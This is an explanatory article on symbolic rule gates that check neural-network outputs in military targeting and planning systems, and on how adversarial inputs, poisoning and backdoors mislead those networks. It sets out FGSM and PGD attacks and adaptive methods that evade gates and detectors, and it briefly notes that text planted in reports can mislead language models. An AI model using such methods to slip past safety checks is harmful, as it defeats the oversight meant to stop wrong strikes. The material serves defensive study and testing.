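# Symbolic gating as a defence against adversarial attacks on learned military decision systems

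## Learned military decision systems and how false inputs mislead them

A learned military decision system is software that uses neural networks to help turn sensor data and intelligence into a military decision. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules that someone has written. This makes it good at tasks for which rules are hard to write, such as telling a tank from a lorry in a blurred radar image. It also leaves the network open to adversarial attack, in which an enemy alters the input, sometimes very slightly, to make the output wrong. Symbolic gating is one proposed defence, which puts a layer of explicit rules between the network and whatever happens next to block outputs that contradict known facts or standing orders. Whether this helps depends on where the networks sit in the path from sensor to action and how an enemy can reach them.

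### From sensor to decision

In an air strike on a vehicle, for example, a drone's camera records video, and an analyst or a program recognises a missile launcher in it. Staff map the launcher alongside other forces and nearby civilians and judge what it is there to do. They use this assessed situation to draw up courses of action, or candidate plans. Someone then orders one of the plans, or a machine carries it out. Each step treats the output of the previous step as fact, so if the launcher is misidentified as a lorry, the decision will be wrong even if every later step works perfectly.

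The best-documented system of this kind in service is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. An operator picks a box, compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users had doubled since January, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran.

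Learning has gone furthest in recognition. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) notes that deep neural networks are now the standard method for interpreting high-resolution synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. Armed forces rely on SAR because it builds images from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud.

Language models came later and handle later steps in the chain. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Anthropic's model Claude was merged with Maven in late 2024 and that commanders have used the combination to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. In 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products, so a different model may take over these functions. In a newer programme, Agent Network, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders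 with options within seconds. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

Planning by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, is still being researched. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, used such a planner in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II that Army researchers had adapted to represent real terrain and units. At each step the planner receives a picture of the map and a list of 287 numbers for details such as unit types, health and positions. It then chooses, for one group of units at a time, such as the tanks or the scouts, either to do nothing or to attack towards one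 of nine sectors of the map. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes the Army's own planning assistant, COA-GPT, which remains a testbed in experiments with soldiers. The use of AI in wargaming is at a similar stage. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reported a senior official's view that AI will change wargaming "in the years to come".

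### How a small change produces a wrong answer

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a learned system gives a wrong output. The standard way to construct one turns the mathematics of training around. During training, an algorithm measures the network's error with a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label y, and adjusts the network's weights w to make L small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image x to make L large. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, does this in one step:

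x' = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL(f(w; x), y))

Here f(w; x) is the network's output for the image x. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. The attack budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value.

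Small changes to an image can mislead a network because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a radar image has 128 by 128 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3 per cent of that range. Suppose also that the loss rises or falls at a rate of 0.01 per unit of brightness at each pixel. Changing one pixel by the full amount then adds only 0.0003 to the loss, but FGSM chooses the direction of each change so that all 16,384 pixels raise the loss, by about 5.1 in total. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label, so this increase cuts that probability from nearly 100 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the loss by only about 0.04, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel, so a network that tolerates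 sensor noise can still fail under attack.

The calculation treats the loss as a straight line, and over a whole budget's distance it usually isn't one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the curvature by taking many short steps and working out the gradient afresh at each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η · sgn(∇ₓL(f(w; x⁽ᵗ⁾), y))]

The step size is η. The operator Π is the projection that gives projected gradient descent (PGD) its name, and it moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value back to that limit. PGD takes more computation than FGSM and generally causes worse errors for the same ε. Dabholkar and colleagues chose FGSM for their attack on the StarCraft planner because it needed less computation.

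Both methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the network's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access. A black-box attacker lacks them and must either estimate the gradient by sending the system many inputs and observing the outputs, or train a substitute network on similar data and attack that instead. Inputs that fool the substitute often fool the real network too. An enemy could seldom send thousands of queries to a fielded targeting system, but might capture a drone carrying the network or steal the weights, so it is prudent for a defender to assume white-box access. More demanding tests use adaptive attacks, whose designers also know about the protective layer and target the whole system.

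The main defence inside the network is adversarial training. Developers generate adversarial inputs during training and teach the network to label them correctly, which turns the usual minimisation of the loss into a contest:

min over w of the average, across the training data, of [ max over x' within ε of x of L(f(w; x'), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's most damaging perturbation within the budget, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is the developer's training of the network against it. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained three networks in this way on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images covering ten classes of ground target. The networks classified 92 to 98 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the same type of attack and budget used in training, accuracy fell to between 75 and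 84 per cent. On FUSAR-Ship, a harder set of ship images, the same three designs scored 45 to 55 per cent on unaltered images and 39 to 42 per cent under attack.

Adversarial training also tends to require larger networks, which are awkward to run on a satellite or a small drone. It prepares a network only for the kinds of change its developers included in training. The attack in *SRAW-Attack* bends and stretches the geometry of a radar image, whereas FGSM and PGD change the brightness of individual pixels. A limit on how much each pixel's brightness may change was not designed to describe geometric distortion.

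### Where an attacker can get in

FGSM and PGD, as written, are digital attacks that change the data after the sensor has recorded it. To use one in war, an enemy would have to break into the sensor, the data link or the computer. Dabholkar and colleagues assume an intruder who intercepts observations on their way to the planner and modifies them, which is a strong assumption. Somebody with that much access could also do cruder harm, such as cutting the feed, but a subtle change lets the attacker mislead the defenders while they go on trusting what they see.

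A physical attack changes the scene rather than the electronics, using paint, a printed patch or a decoy. Camouflage is much older than neural networks, but attackers can now design the pattern to fool a particular recogniser. They have less control than in a digital attack because they cannot set each pixel, and the pattern has to keep working as distance, light and viewing angle change. Viewing angle is especially difficult with radar because a vehicle's echo varies sharply with it. *SAIPAS* (2025) presents physical attacks on radar target recognition that are meant to work across viewing angles, but tests them in simulation.

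An enemy can also attack the signal itself, transmitting towards a sensor to corrupt the measurement while it is being made, with no access to the computer behind it. The experiments in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) did this to short-range imagers, a civilian technology used in airport body scanners, and made targets vanish from the image or turn into different ones. Learned image-reconstruction methods were harder to fool than classical ones, so replacing older signal processing with a neural network does not always make a sensor easier to deceive. Hiding a target from the learned methods took on average about 4.6 times the power of the imager's own signal, compared with 0.23 times for the classical algorithms.

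Researchers disagree somewhat about how visible such attacks must be. Wickramasinghe and colleagues write that changes too small for a person to notice can mislead radar recognition. *SRAW-Attack* argues that radar images contain so little information that effective attacks tend to need stronger and more conspicuous changes. If that is right, a person who looks at the image has a fair chance of catching them. However, CSIS cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from one commercial company's satellites. In Maven, people check the boxes that the software draws. If the software misses a launcher, it draws no box, so nothing prompts anyone to look there.

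All of these attacks happen after training, while the network is in use. An enemy can also tamper with the training data, which is known as poisoning. The aim may be to worsen the network's overall performance or to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that the enemy can later display. *AutoDetect* (2025) proposes a way to detect poisoning in military object detection. Language models can be attacked through text, and a sentence planted in an intercepted report can mislead them much as a painted patch misleads an image network.

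### What is different about war

Much of the research on adversarial inputs developed around photographs and road signs, where the attacker is often hypothetical. Military systems face real attackers with money, engineers and a strong reason to keep trying. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for confidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will function "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and for any AI in them to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. It does not specify how much resistance is enough. It also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it appears not to cover advisory software. An update to the directive was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

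Real data are scarce as well. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute the shortage of public labelled radar images to cost and secrecy. The MSTAR benchmark they use has 2,747 training images, and their ship set has only 500. Developers also cannot collect examples of a deception that the enemy has not yet tried. A network trained on few examples may rely on any feature that happens to separate them. *SRAW-Attack* includes a heat map in which a radar recogniser gives more weight to the ground around the target than to the target itself. Tests on similar images can miss this flaw, which an enemy can then exploit.

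In warfare, adversaries routinely attack sensors with jamming and false signals. Dabholkar and colleagues point out, however, that earlier studies testing command-and-control agents assumed that the agents received uncorrupted information.

Wrongly attacking and wrongly holding fire can both kill people. A mistaken attack can happen without an adversary's interference, as a strike on a girls' school in Iran showed. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation, which Defense One (2026) describes, found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. US policy requires humans to select every target, but they did not catch the error. An enemy who could deliberately insert false information of this kind would be exploiting the same weakness.

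A system's failure to fire when it should is harder to document but just as real. In *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026), Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, describes operators who have seconds to respond to drones arriving in large numbers and who worry about using up scarce interceptors. An enemy gains if the defence mistakes a real drone for a bird or spends an interceptor on a decoy. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot keep within its commander's intentions must end the engagement or ask the operator. That is sensible when the object in doubt is a building, which will still be there in an hour, but stopping to ask about a drone a few seconds away may let it through.

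## What a symbolic gate is

A symbolic gate is a layer of explicit rules that, at run time, can pass, block, replace or refer to a human the output of a neural network. In mathematical terms it is a function of three inputs:

G(o, F, R) → pass, block, replace with o′, or refer

Here o is the network's output, such as a label or a proposed action. F is a set of facts about the situation, and R is the rule base, which contains the rules and background facts that the gate applies. "Symbolic" means that the facts and rules, such as "vehicle 7 has a turret", are written in a formal language, so a person can read them and an ordinary program can check them.

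Suppose that a network labels a vehicle in a drone's video "tank", and that the rule base contains this invented rule:

tank(v) → tracks(v) ∧ turret(v) ∧ speed(v) < 150 km/h

The arrow means "if, then" and ∧ means "and", so any tank must have tracks and a turret and be moving at less than 150 km/h. One detector finds tracks, another finds no turret, and a radar measures 40 km/h. The label "tank" conflicts with the missing turret. Depending on its design, the gate blocks the label, replaces it with one that fits the facts, such as "armoured personnel carrier", or refers the image to an analyst.

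The rule can show that the label "tank" is wrong but not that it is right, because a self-propelled howitzer also has tracks and a turret. It also does nothing when the network labels a real tank "lorry", so catching that error takes another rule, such as "no lorry has a turret". A wrong output that the gate lets through is called a bypass, and a correct output that it stops is called a false block, for example when a camouflage net hides a real tank's turret and the gate stops the label "tank".

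The example is a consistency gate, which checks whether a classification agrees with other facts about the same object or scene. An action gate limits which actions a learned policy may take in a given state. A shield is an action gate that engineers compute from a formal model and a safety rule. Published definitions differ mainly in what the gate may return. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) check the actions of a language model that handles airline bookings, and return only "allow" or "reject". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a function for aircraft and other machines that takes the machine's state and its controller's proposed command, and returns a safe command as close as possible to the original.

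### Similar arrangements that are not gates

Developers can use rules to train a network and then leave them out of the finished system. They add a penalty for breaking the rule to the training loss L:

L_total = L + λ · p(tank) · (1 − p(turret))

The two probabilities are the network's outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An image with p(tank) = 0.9 and p(turret) = 0.1 adds 0.81λ to the loss, so training steers the network away from that combination. The penalty is calculated only during training, so if an enemy's altered image later produces 0.9 and 0.1, the system still outputs "tank". The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) notes that such methods can learn from less data but cannot guarantee that outputs obey the rules.

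*Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) compares three ways of using the same rules. In a simulated maze, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, and the rules specified when it could pick up, drop or open things. Without the rules, it succeeded in 88.8 per cent of attempts. Success rose to 90.0 per cent when the rules checked a finished policy at run time, and to 98.2 per cent when they also applied during training. A third version, which trained part of the network to imitate the rules and then removed the rules, reached 93.8 per cent, but it was the only one of the three that could still take a forbidden action. The maze had no attacker, so these figures measure task success, not resistance to attack.

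A reasoning program computes an answer instead of checking one. In a standard exercise for DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines networks with logic, a network reads handwritten digits and a logic program adds them up. A similar program could conclude "tank" from tracks, a turret and a gun. If an enemy hid the turret, the program would reach the wrong answer, whereas a gate could detect a conflict between the facts and a separate network's label. One system can contain both a reasoning program and a gate. When Oswald and colleagues applied their rules during training as well, the rules triggered actions such as picking up the key, and the network only steered. The network did not propose those actions, so the gate had no proposals to check.

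A learned filter sits in the same place as a symbolic gate, but a second neural network makes the decision. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a Meta model that sorts a language model's inputs and outputs into safety categories and flags or blocks violations. A learned filter can cover harms that are hard to write down as rules, but its coverage depends on its training examples, and an adversarial input may fool it too. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) argues that learned filters make forbidden actions less likely, while symbolic filters can rule some of them out.

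A human approval step relies on a person's judgement, as when a Maven operator decides which of the software's yellow boxes to act on. A gate can send cases to a person, but its rules must select which ones, so a system that sends every output to a human has an approval step but no gate.

### Choices in building a gate

The designer has to decide whether the rules are hard or weighted. A hard rule overrides the network however high a probability it gives, while a weighted rule only lowers the output's score. Suppose a weighted gate converts the network's probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtracts 3 if the vehicle has no turret. If the network gives "tank" a probability of 95 per cent, the log-odds are 2.9. The penalty reduces them to −0.1, or about 49 per cent, and the label fails. If an attack raises the network's probability to 99.9 per cent, the log-odds are 6.9 before the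 penalty and 3.9 after it, or about 98 per cent, so the label passes even though the turret is still missing. A hard rule would reject the label in both cases, but it would also reject a real tank with a hidden turret, however clear the rest of the image. *Chimera* (2026), a design for analysing computer-network traffic, uses both kinds of rule. It checks the hard rules first and combines the weighted scores only if no hard rule vetoes the result.

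Rules can also act before or after the network makes its choice. In action masking, the rules remove forbidden options before the network chooses. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this during training, so the agent never tries an action whose preconditions are false. Masking can hide a problem when the output is a label. Suppose the network gives "tank" a probability of 0.90, "armoured personnel carrier" 0.07 and "lorry" 0.03. If the rules remove "tank" and the system rescales the rest to total 1, "armoured personnel carrier" rises to 0.70. Later steps then receive a fairly confident label, with no sign that the network strongly preferred "tank". A gate that acts after the choice can record this conflict, which may be the only trace of an attack.

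The gate's facts may come from the same image, another sensor or a stored record. A neural network usually does the symbol grounding, the step that turns sensor data into facts, so the facts can be wrong too. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception. Missing facts also cause problems. If the gate treats "no turret found" as "no turret", it blocks the label on every tank whose turret is out of sight. If it treats the turret as unknown and passes the label, an enemy can disable the rule by covering that part of the vehicle. Stored records avoid the camera's errors but go out of date, so a rule that checked old intelligence on the Iranian school would have found it listed as a military building.

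Finally, the system needs a fallback action for when the gate blocks an action. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which step in briefly and then hand back control, from reversionary controllers, which finish the task in a simpler, verified way. The US Air Force's F-16s have carried a recovery system since 2014, though it overrides a human pilot rather than a network. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The recovery system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

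Pulling up is a good response to almost any dive, but a targeting system has no such reliable response, because holding fire can also lead to deaths. Replacing an output is also dangerous. The run-time check in Oswald and colleagues' maze could supply an action that the network had not proposed, if exactly one action was legal. That is useful for picking up keys, but on a weapon it could let the gate start an attack.

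Designers must also choose what happens if the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the booking go ahead so that software faults do not cause false blocks. For a gate on strike orders, blocking would usually be the safer default.

### A formula that fits almost any combination

Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, make a general case for combining networks and rules in defence. Neural networks learn patterns from large amounts of data but often lack explicit knowledge and logical reasoning. Symbolic systems have both but struggle to learn from data. Hagos and Rawat argue that a combination could use the knowledge of military experts and give commanders reasons they can inspect, which would help with accountability and compliance with the laws of war. They suggest uses from target recognition to logistics and point to ANSR, a research programme at the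 Pentagon's agency DARPA, as a promising effort. They represent such systems with this formula:

yᵢ = g(f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ), zᵢ)

The inner part is an ordinary artificial neuron. It multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds the results and a constant bᵢ, and applies a function f to the sum. The symbol zᵢ stands for a rule or other symbolic information, and a function g combines it with the neuron's output to give yᵢ. Hagos and Rawat note that g "can vary widely".

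To see how widely, let a be the inner part, and suppose an attack has raised a to 0.999 for "tank". Let z be 1 if the vehicle satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Suppose the vehicle has no turret, so z = 0.

- With g(a, z) = a, the rule has no effect and the output stays at 0.999. This describes an ordinary network, including one that learned from a rule penalty.
- With the weighted penalty described above, the output is 0.98.
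- With g(a, z) = a · z, the rule is a hard gate and the output is 0.
- With g(a, z) = z, the rules decide alone and the network is irrelevant.

All four fit the formula, but they range from giving no protection against this attack to blocking it completely. The formula therefore cannot be used to judge how robust a system is. A claim about robustness would need a limit on how much y can change when an attacker alters x within a given budget. That limit depends on the choice of g and on where z comes from, which the formula does not specify. If a detector computes z from the same image, the attacker may be able to change z from 0 to 1, and the hard gate then returns 0.999. Hagos and Rawat do not offer the formula as a defence. To protect against adversarial attacks, they recommend adversarial training, formally verifying the symbolic parts and using several models together.

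Adding rules can spread an error from one network to others. *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (2019) gives a toy example in which several networks' outputs must together satisfy a hard constraint, and fooling one network changes the others' answers. In the vehicle case, a system that looks for the most probable consistent combination of outputs might change a correct "lorry" to "tank" because of a falsely detected turret. Rules protect only against what they exclude, as *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) found for backdoors.

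### Two hard cases

A single network can supply both the label and the facts used to check it, with separate outputs for "tank", "tracks" and "turret". This still meets the definition of a gate, because explicit rules check each label and can stop it. But the protection may be weak, because the outputs share much of the network's internal calculation. One altered image can raise "tank" and "turret" together, and the rule cannot detect the error.

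Training can make the problem worse. Marra and colleagues imagine a network that is given three images of digits and trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the intermediate symbols do not mean what they should. A network trained to keep its own "tank" and "turret" outputs consistent might similarly make them agree whether or not a turret is there, and the gate would then rarely block anything.

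In the extreme case, the system derives the facts from the label. If it fills in "has tracks", "has a turret" and a typical speed whenever the label is "tank", the facts always satisfy the rule. Such a layer passes every output, so it is not a gate, however many rules it contains. Aircraft engineers take the opposite approach. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a safety mechanism whose design is "completely independent" of the main controller.

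The other hard case is a rule base written by a language model. The system is a symbolic gate if the model writes the rules beforehand and an ordinary program applies them unchanged, but a learned filter if the model interprets the rules afresh for each decision. Hong and colleagues count both arrangements as probabilistic, with no guarantees. That seems too strict for fixed rules, because engineers can analyse a written rule however it was produced, though they still cannot assume that it expresses what the commander wanted.

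Rules written by language models have had mixed results. For a robot agent, *AgentSpec* (2025) reports a precision of about 96 per cent, so almost all the blocks were justified, but a recall of about 71 per cent, so the rules missed nearly three in ten unsafe cases. *AIR* (2026) found that rules written by OpenAI's GPT-5 worked well overall, though some followed the examples too closely and others were too abstract. A model that has learned from typical photographs might, for instance, require every tank to show a long gun barrel, and so block a tank that is facing the camera. Simple, explicit rules can also be inaccurate. One of the four simple gates that Reddy and colleagues tested had a precision of only 5 per cent.

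### Names for the same idea

"Symbolic gating" is not a settled term. The software company JumpCloud has a glossary entry, *What Is Symbolic Rule Verification Gating?* (2026), and *NS-VLA* (2026) uses "symbolic precondition gate" for a rule that must confirm a network's judgement before a robot moves to its next step. Most related research uses other names. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers in many fields have independently reinvented run time assurance, and they list aliases including "safety filtering", "sandboxing" and "emergency braking". In computer security, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) traces the idea to execution monitors, which Fred Schneider analysed in 2000.

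| Name | Usual field | What the layer does |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Reinforcement learning | Vetoes or corrects an unsafe action |
| Action mask | Reinforcement learning | Removes forbidden actions before the choice |
| Run time assurance, safety filter | Aircraft, spacecraft and robots | Changes or replaces an unsafe command |
| Execution monitor | Computer security | Stops a program before it breaks a rule |
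| Edit automaton | Computer security | Suppresses or inserts a program's actions |
| Symbolic guardrail, pre-execution gate | Language-model agents | Checks an action before it takes effect |

"Neurosymbolic AI" is a much broader term for combinations of learning and symbolic reasoning. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, allow the symbolic part to be any computer program, so many neurosymbolic systems contain no gate. "Runtime verification" often means something other than gating. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) uses it for detecting violations after they have happened, which would be too late for a missile launch, and uses "runtime enforcement" for blocking or changing unsafe actions.

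## The argument for gating, and how to test it

An enemy may be able to trick a network that identifies vehicles into classifying a lorry as a tank, perhaps to draw a missile. It should be harder to also make the lorry appear to have everything a tank must have. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of one network that detects cats, another that detects animals, and a rule that every cat is an animal. If an attacker makes the first network classify a stop sign as a cat, but the second still outputs "not an animal", the two outputs break the rule. They argue that the system has a chance of correcting the error as long as the attacker cannot change all the outputs in a logically consistent way.

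### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument for gating has four premises:

1. An attack that fools the network tends to produce an output that breaks a known rule.
2. The same attack does not also control the facts that the rules read.
3. The rules are correct and cover the errors that matter.
4. Blocking is safer than acting.

If all four hold, the attacker must defeat two unlike things at once, a learned recogniser and a written rule.

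The first premise requires the wrong output to conflict with a rule. Calling a lorry a tank breaks the turret rule, but calling a tank a self-propelled howitzer may not break any. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, measured how often attacks break rules in two civilian tasks, detecting network intrusions and phishing websites. The rules linked the features of a single record. For example, only a connection that uses TCP can carry TCP flags. Up to 82 per cent of the inputs that PGD produced broke at least one rule.

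PGD does not enforce such rules, however. Sheatsley and colleagues also built an attack that changes one feature at a time, and after ten steps only about 10 per cent of its inputs broke a rule, compared with nearly 60 per cent for PGD. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) found the same pattern in images with several labels. Simple attacks on one label changed related labels in ways that a consistency check could detect, while attacks designed to preserve the relations between labels evaded it. The first premise therefore fits attackers who ignore the rules better than attackers who know them.

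The second premise is that the gate's facts come from somewhere the attack does not reach. It is false in a shared failure, when one manipulation misleads both the network and the detectors that supply those facts. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* shows how much this premise matters. It compared pairs of models with the same image network. One model in each pair had an ordinary output layer, and the other passed the network's findings to a logic program. The attacker planted a backdoor by tampering with a tenth of the training data, so that a small patch in an image would trigger a chosen answer.

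In one task, the models added a handwritten digit to a second number, which they received as data that the attacker could not alter. The patch made the ordinary model answer "9" in 99.8 per cent of cases, and the model with logic in 9.8 per cent. In a driving task, all 21 facts that the logic used came from the attacked image, and the patch produced the action "forward" in 97.9 per cent of cases without the logic and 97.3 per cent with it. (These figures count only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attacker added the patch.) The logic did completely stop attacks that aimed to produce the contradictory command "forward and stop", which succeeded in 99.7 per cent of cases without it.

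The paper explains these results with a quantity called reachability:

R(y) = max over z of P(K(z, c) = y)

Here y is the attacker's target, z is the forged fact, c is the clean fact, and K is the logic program. R(y) is the largest share of cases in which a single forged fact leads the program to the target. In an addition task, a patch that always turns the first image into a 4 produces a sum of 9 only when the second number is 5, so R(9) is about 0.1. In a multiplication task, R(0) is 1 because zero times anything is zero, and R(13) is 0 because no two digits multiply to 13. A defender can calculate these limits before running any attack.

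The limit assumes that the trigger always forges the same fact. An attacker who could see the second number and tailor each image to it would escape the limit for sums, since for every second number from 0 to 9 some digit brings the total to 9. The logic program also computed answers rather than checking them, so it was not a gate. But a gate depends on its facts in the same way, and a rule adds little protection if the attacker can forge every fact it uses. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) demonstrated a shared failure in *ADC*. In most of their tests, altering a photograph fooled an object detector more than 85 per cent of the time, and the same alteration evaded a check on the surrounding scene more than 80 per cent of the time, although that check was itself neural.

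The third premise can fail because a rule is wrong or because a rule is missing. "Every tank has a turret" is wrong, for example, because Sweden's Stridsvagn 103, in service until the 1990s, had none. Rules that a program learns from data can also be wrong. Sheatsley and colleagues used a method that starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that some observation contradicts. The remaining rules forbid things that never appeared in the data, which may be impossible or merely rare. In their tests, 1.7 per cent of new, unaltered traffic records and 0.45 per cent of new website records broke a learned rule. A rule base learned from peacetime images could forbid things that become common in war.

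The fourth premise requires a fallback action that does less harm than the wrong output would, and there may be no such action when a drone is seconds away. Even where blocking a wrong output is clearly right, the gate will also block some correct outputs, so the premise depends on how often it blocks each kind.

### The chance of a bypass

The definition of conditional probability splits the chance of a bypass into two factors:

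P(bypass) = P(network wrong) × P(gate passes given network wrong)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks make the network call a lorry a tank in 60 per cent of attempts. The gate accepts "tank" only if separate detectors report tracks, a turret and a gun. If the attacker has a 0.3 chance of forging each attribute, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of forging all three is 0.3³, or 0.027. The chance of a bypass is then 0.6 × 0.027, or 1.6 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without a gate. If instead a single manipulation has a 0.8 chance of forging all three attributes at once, the chance of a bypass is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent. The gate and the network are the same in both cases, but in the second the detectors' errors are linked.

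Formal results in this field can depend on the same assumption. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, studied a main network supported by helper networks and weighted rules. For a simplified case in which the main network is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones, they proved that

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

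There are n helpers whose findings support an answer and n whose findings count against it. In this formula, α is the chance that a helper triggers its rule when it should, and ε is the chance that it does so when it should not (ε is not the attack budget here). With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the guaranteed accuracy is 88 per cent for n = 3 and above 99.9 per cent for n = 10. The proof assumes that the networks err independently, given the true label and whether the input is clean or attacked. If one painted pattern fools all the helpers, adding more does not improve accuracy in this way.

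Gaps in the rules also put a lower limit on the chance of a bypass. If, in the independent case, one in ten of the network's wrong outputs breaks no rule even when every fact is true, the gate passes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or 12.4 per cent, of wrong outputs. The chance of a bypass then rises from 1.6 to 7.5 per cent. Doubling the number of detectors to six lowers it only to 6.0 per cent, because detectors cannot help with errors that the rules do not cover. An attacker who knows the rules will also aim for those errors, so their share under attack could be much higher than one in ten.

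Adding detectors also increases false blocks. If each of the three detectors misses its attribute on 2 per cent of clean images of real tanks, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so and causes a false block is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. With six detectors, it is 11.4 per cent.

How serious this is depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the network classifies 10,000 vehicles, of which 9,900 are real tanks that it labels correctly. In the other 100 cases, an enemy tries to make it label something else a "tank", and 60 of these attempts succeed. In the independent case, the gate stops about 58 of the 60 errors, but it also stops about 582 correct labels. There are ten false blocks for each error caught, so blocking is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong label does more than ten times as much harm as withholding a right one. With the shared failure, the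 gate catches only 12 errors for the same 582 false blocks, and the ratio rises to nearly 50. Such a ratio may well be justified when a wrong label could lead to a strike on civilians, but it may not be when a false block could mean failing to stop an incoming missile.

### Attacks aimed at the whole system

Measuring the two factors in the bypass formula separately and multiplying the results would be a mistake, because an attacker wants the largest product, and the attack that fools the network most often may not achieve it. Suppose one attack fools the network in 60 per cent of attempts but gets past the gate in only 2.7 per cent of those cases. Another, which uses part of its budget against the gate's detectors, fools the network in 40 per cent of attempts but gets past the gate in half of those. The second attack has a bypass rate of 20 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for the first,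 even though it would look weaker in a test of the network alone.

A test therefore has to use adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the defence. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. These might correspond to an enemy who has never encountered the gate, one who has read the published research behind it, and one who has captured a working copy.

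An attack may fail to exploit a gate even when the attacker knows exactly how the gate works. FGSM and PGD both need a gradient to follow, and a hard rule has no useful one. Suppose the gate blocks "tank" whenever a detector's turret score is below 0.5, and the current score is 0.20. An alteration that raises the score to 0.21 brings the attacker closer to the threshold, but the gate still outputs "block", so the gradient through the gate is zero. The attack stalls, and the experiment records a success for the defence.

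The attack has failed to find a way through, but one may still exist. The turret score varies smoothly, so a tester can let the attack follow the score while using the real rule to judge the result. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) turned this idea into a general method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their attack runs the real defence to get its output, then uses a smooth approximation of the part without a usable gradient to calculate the next change. They examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

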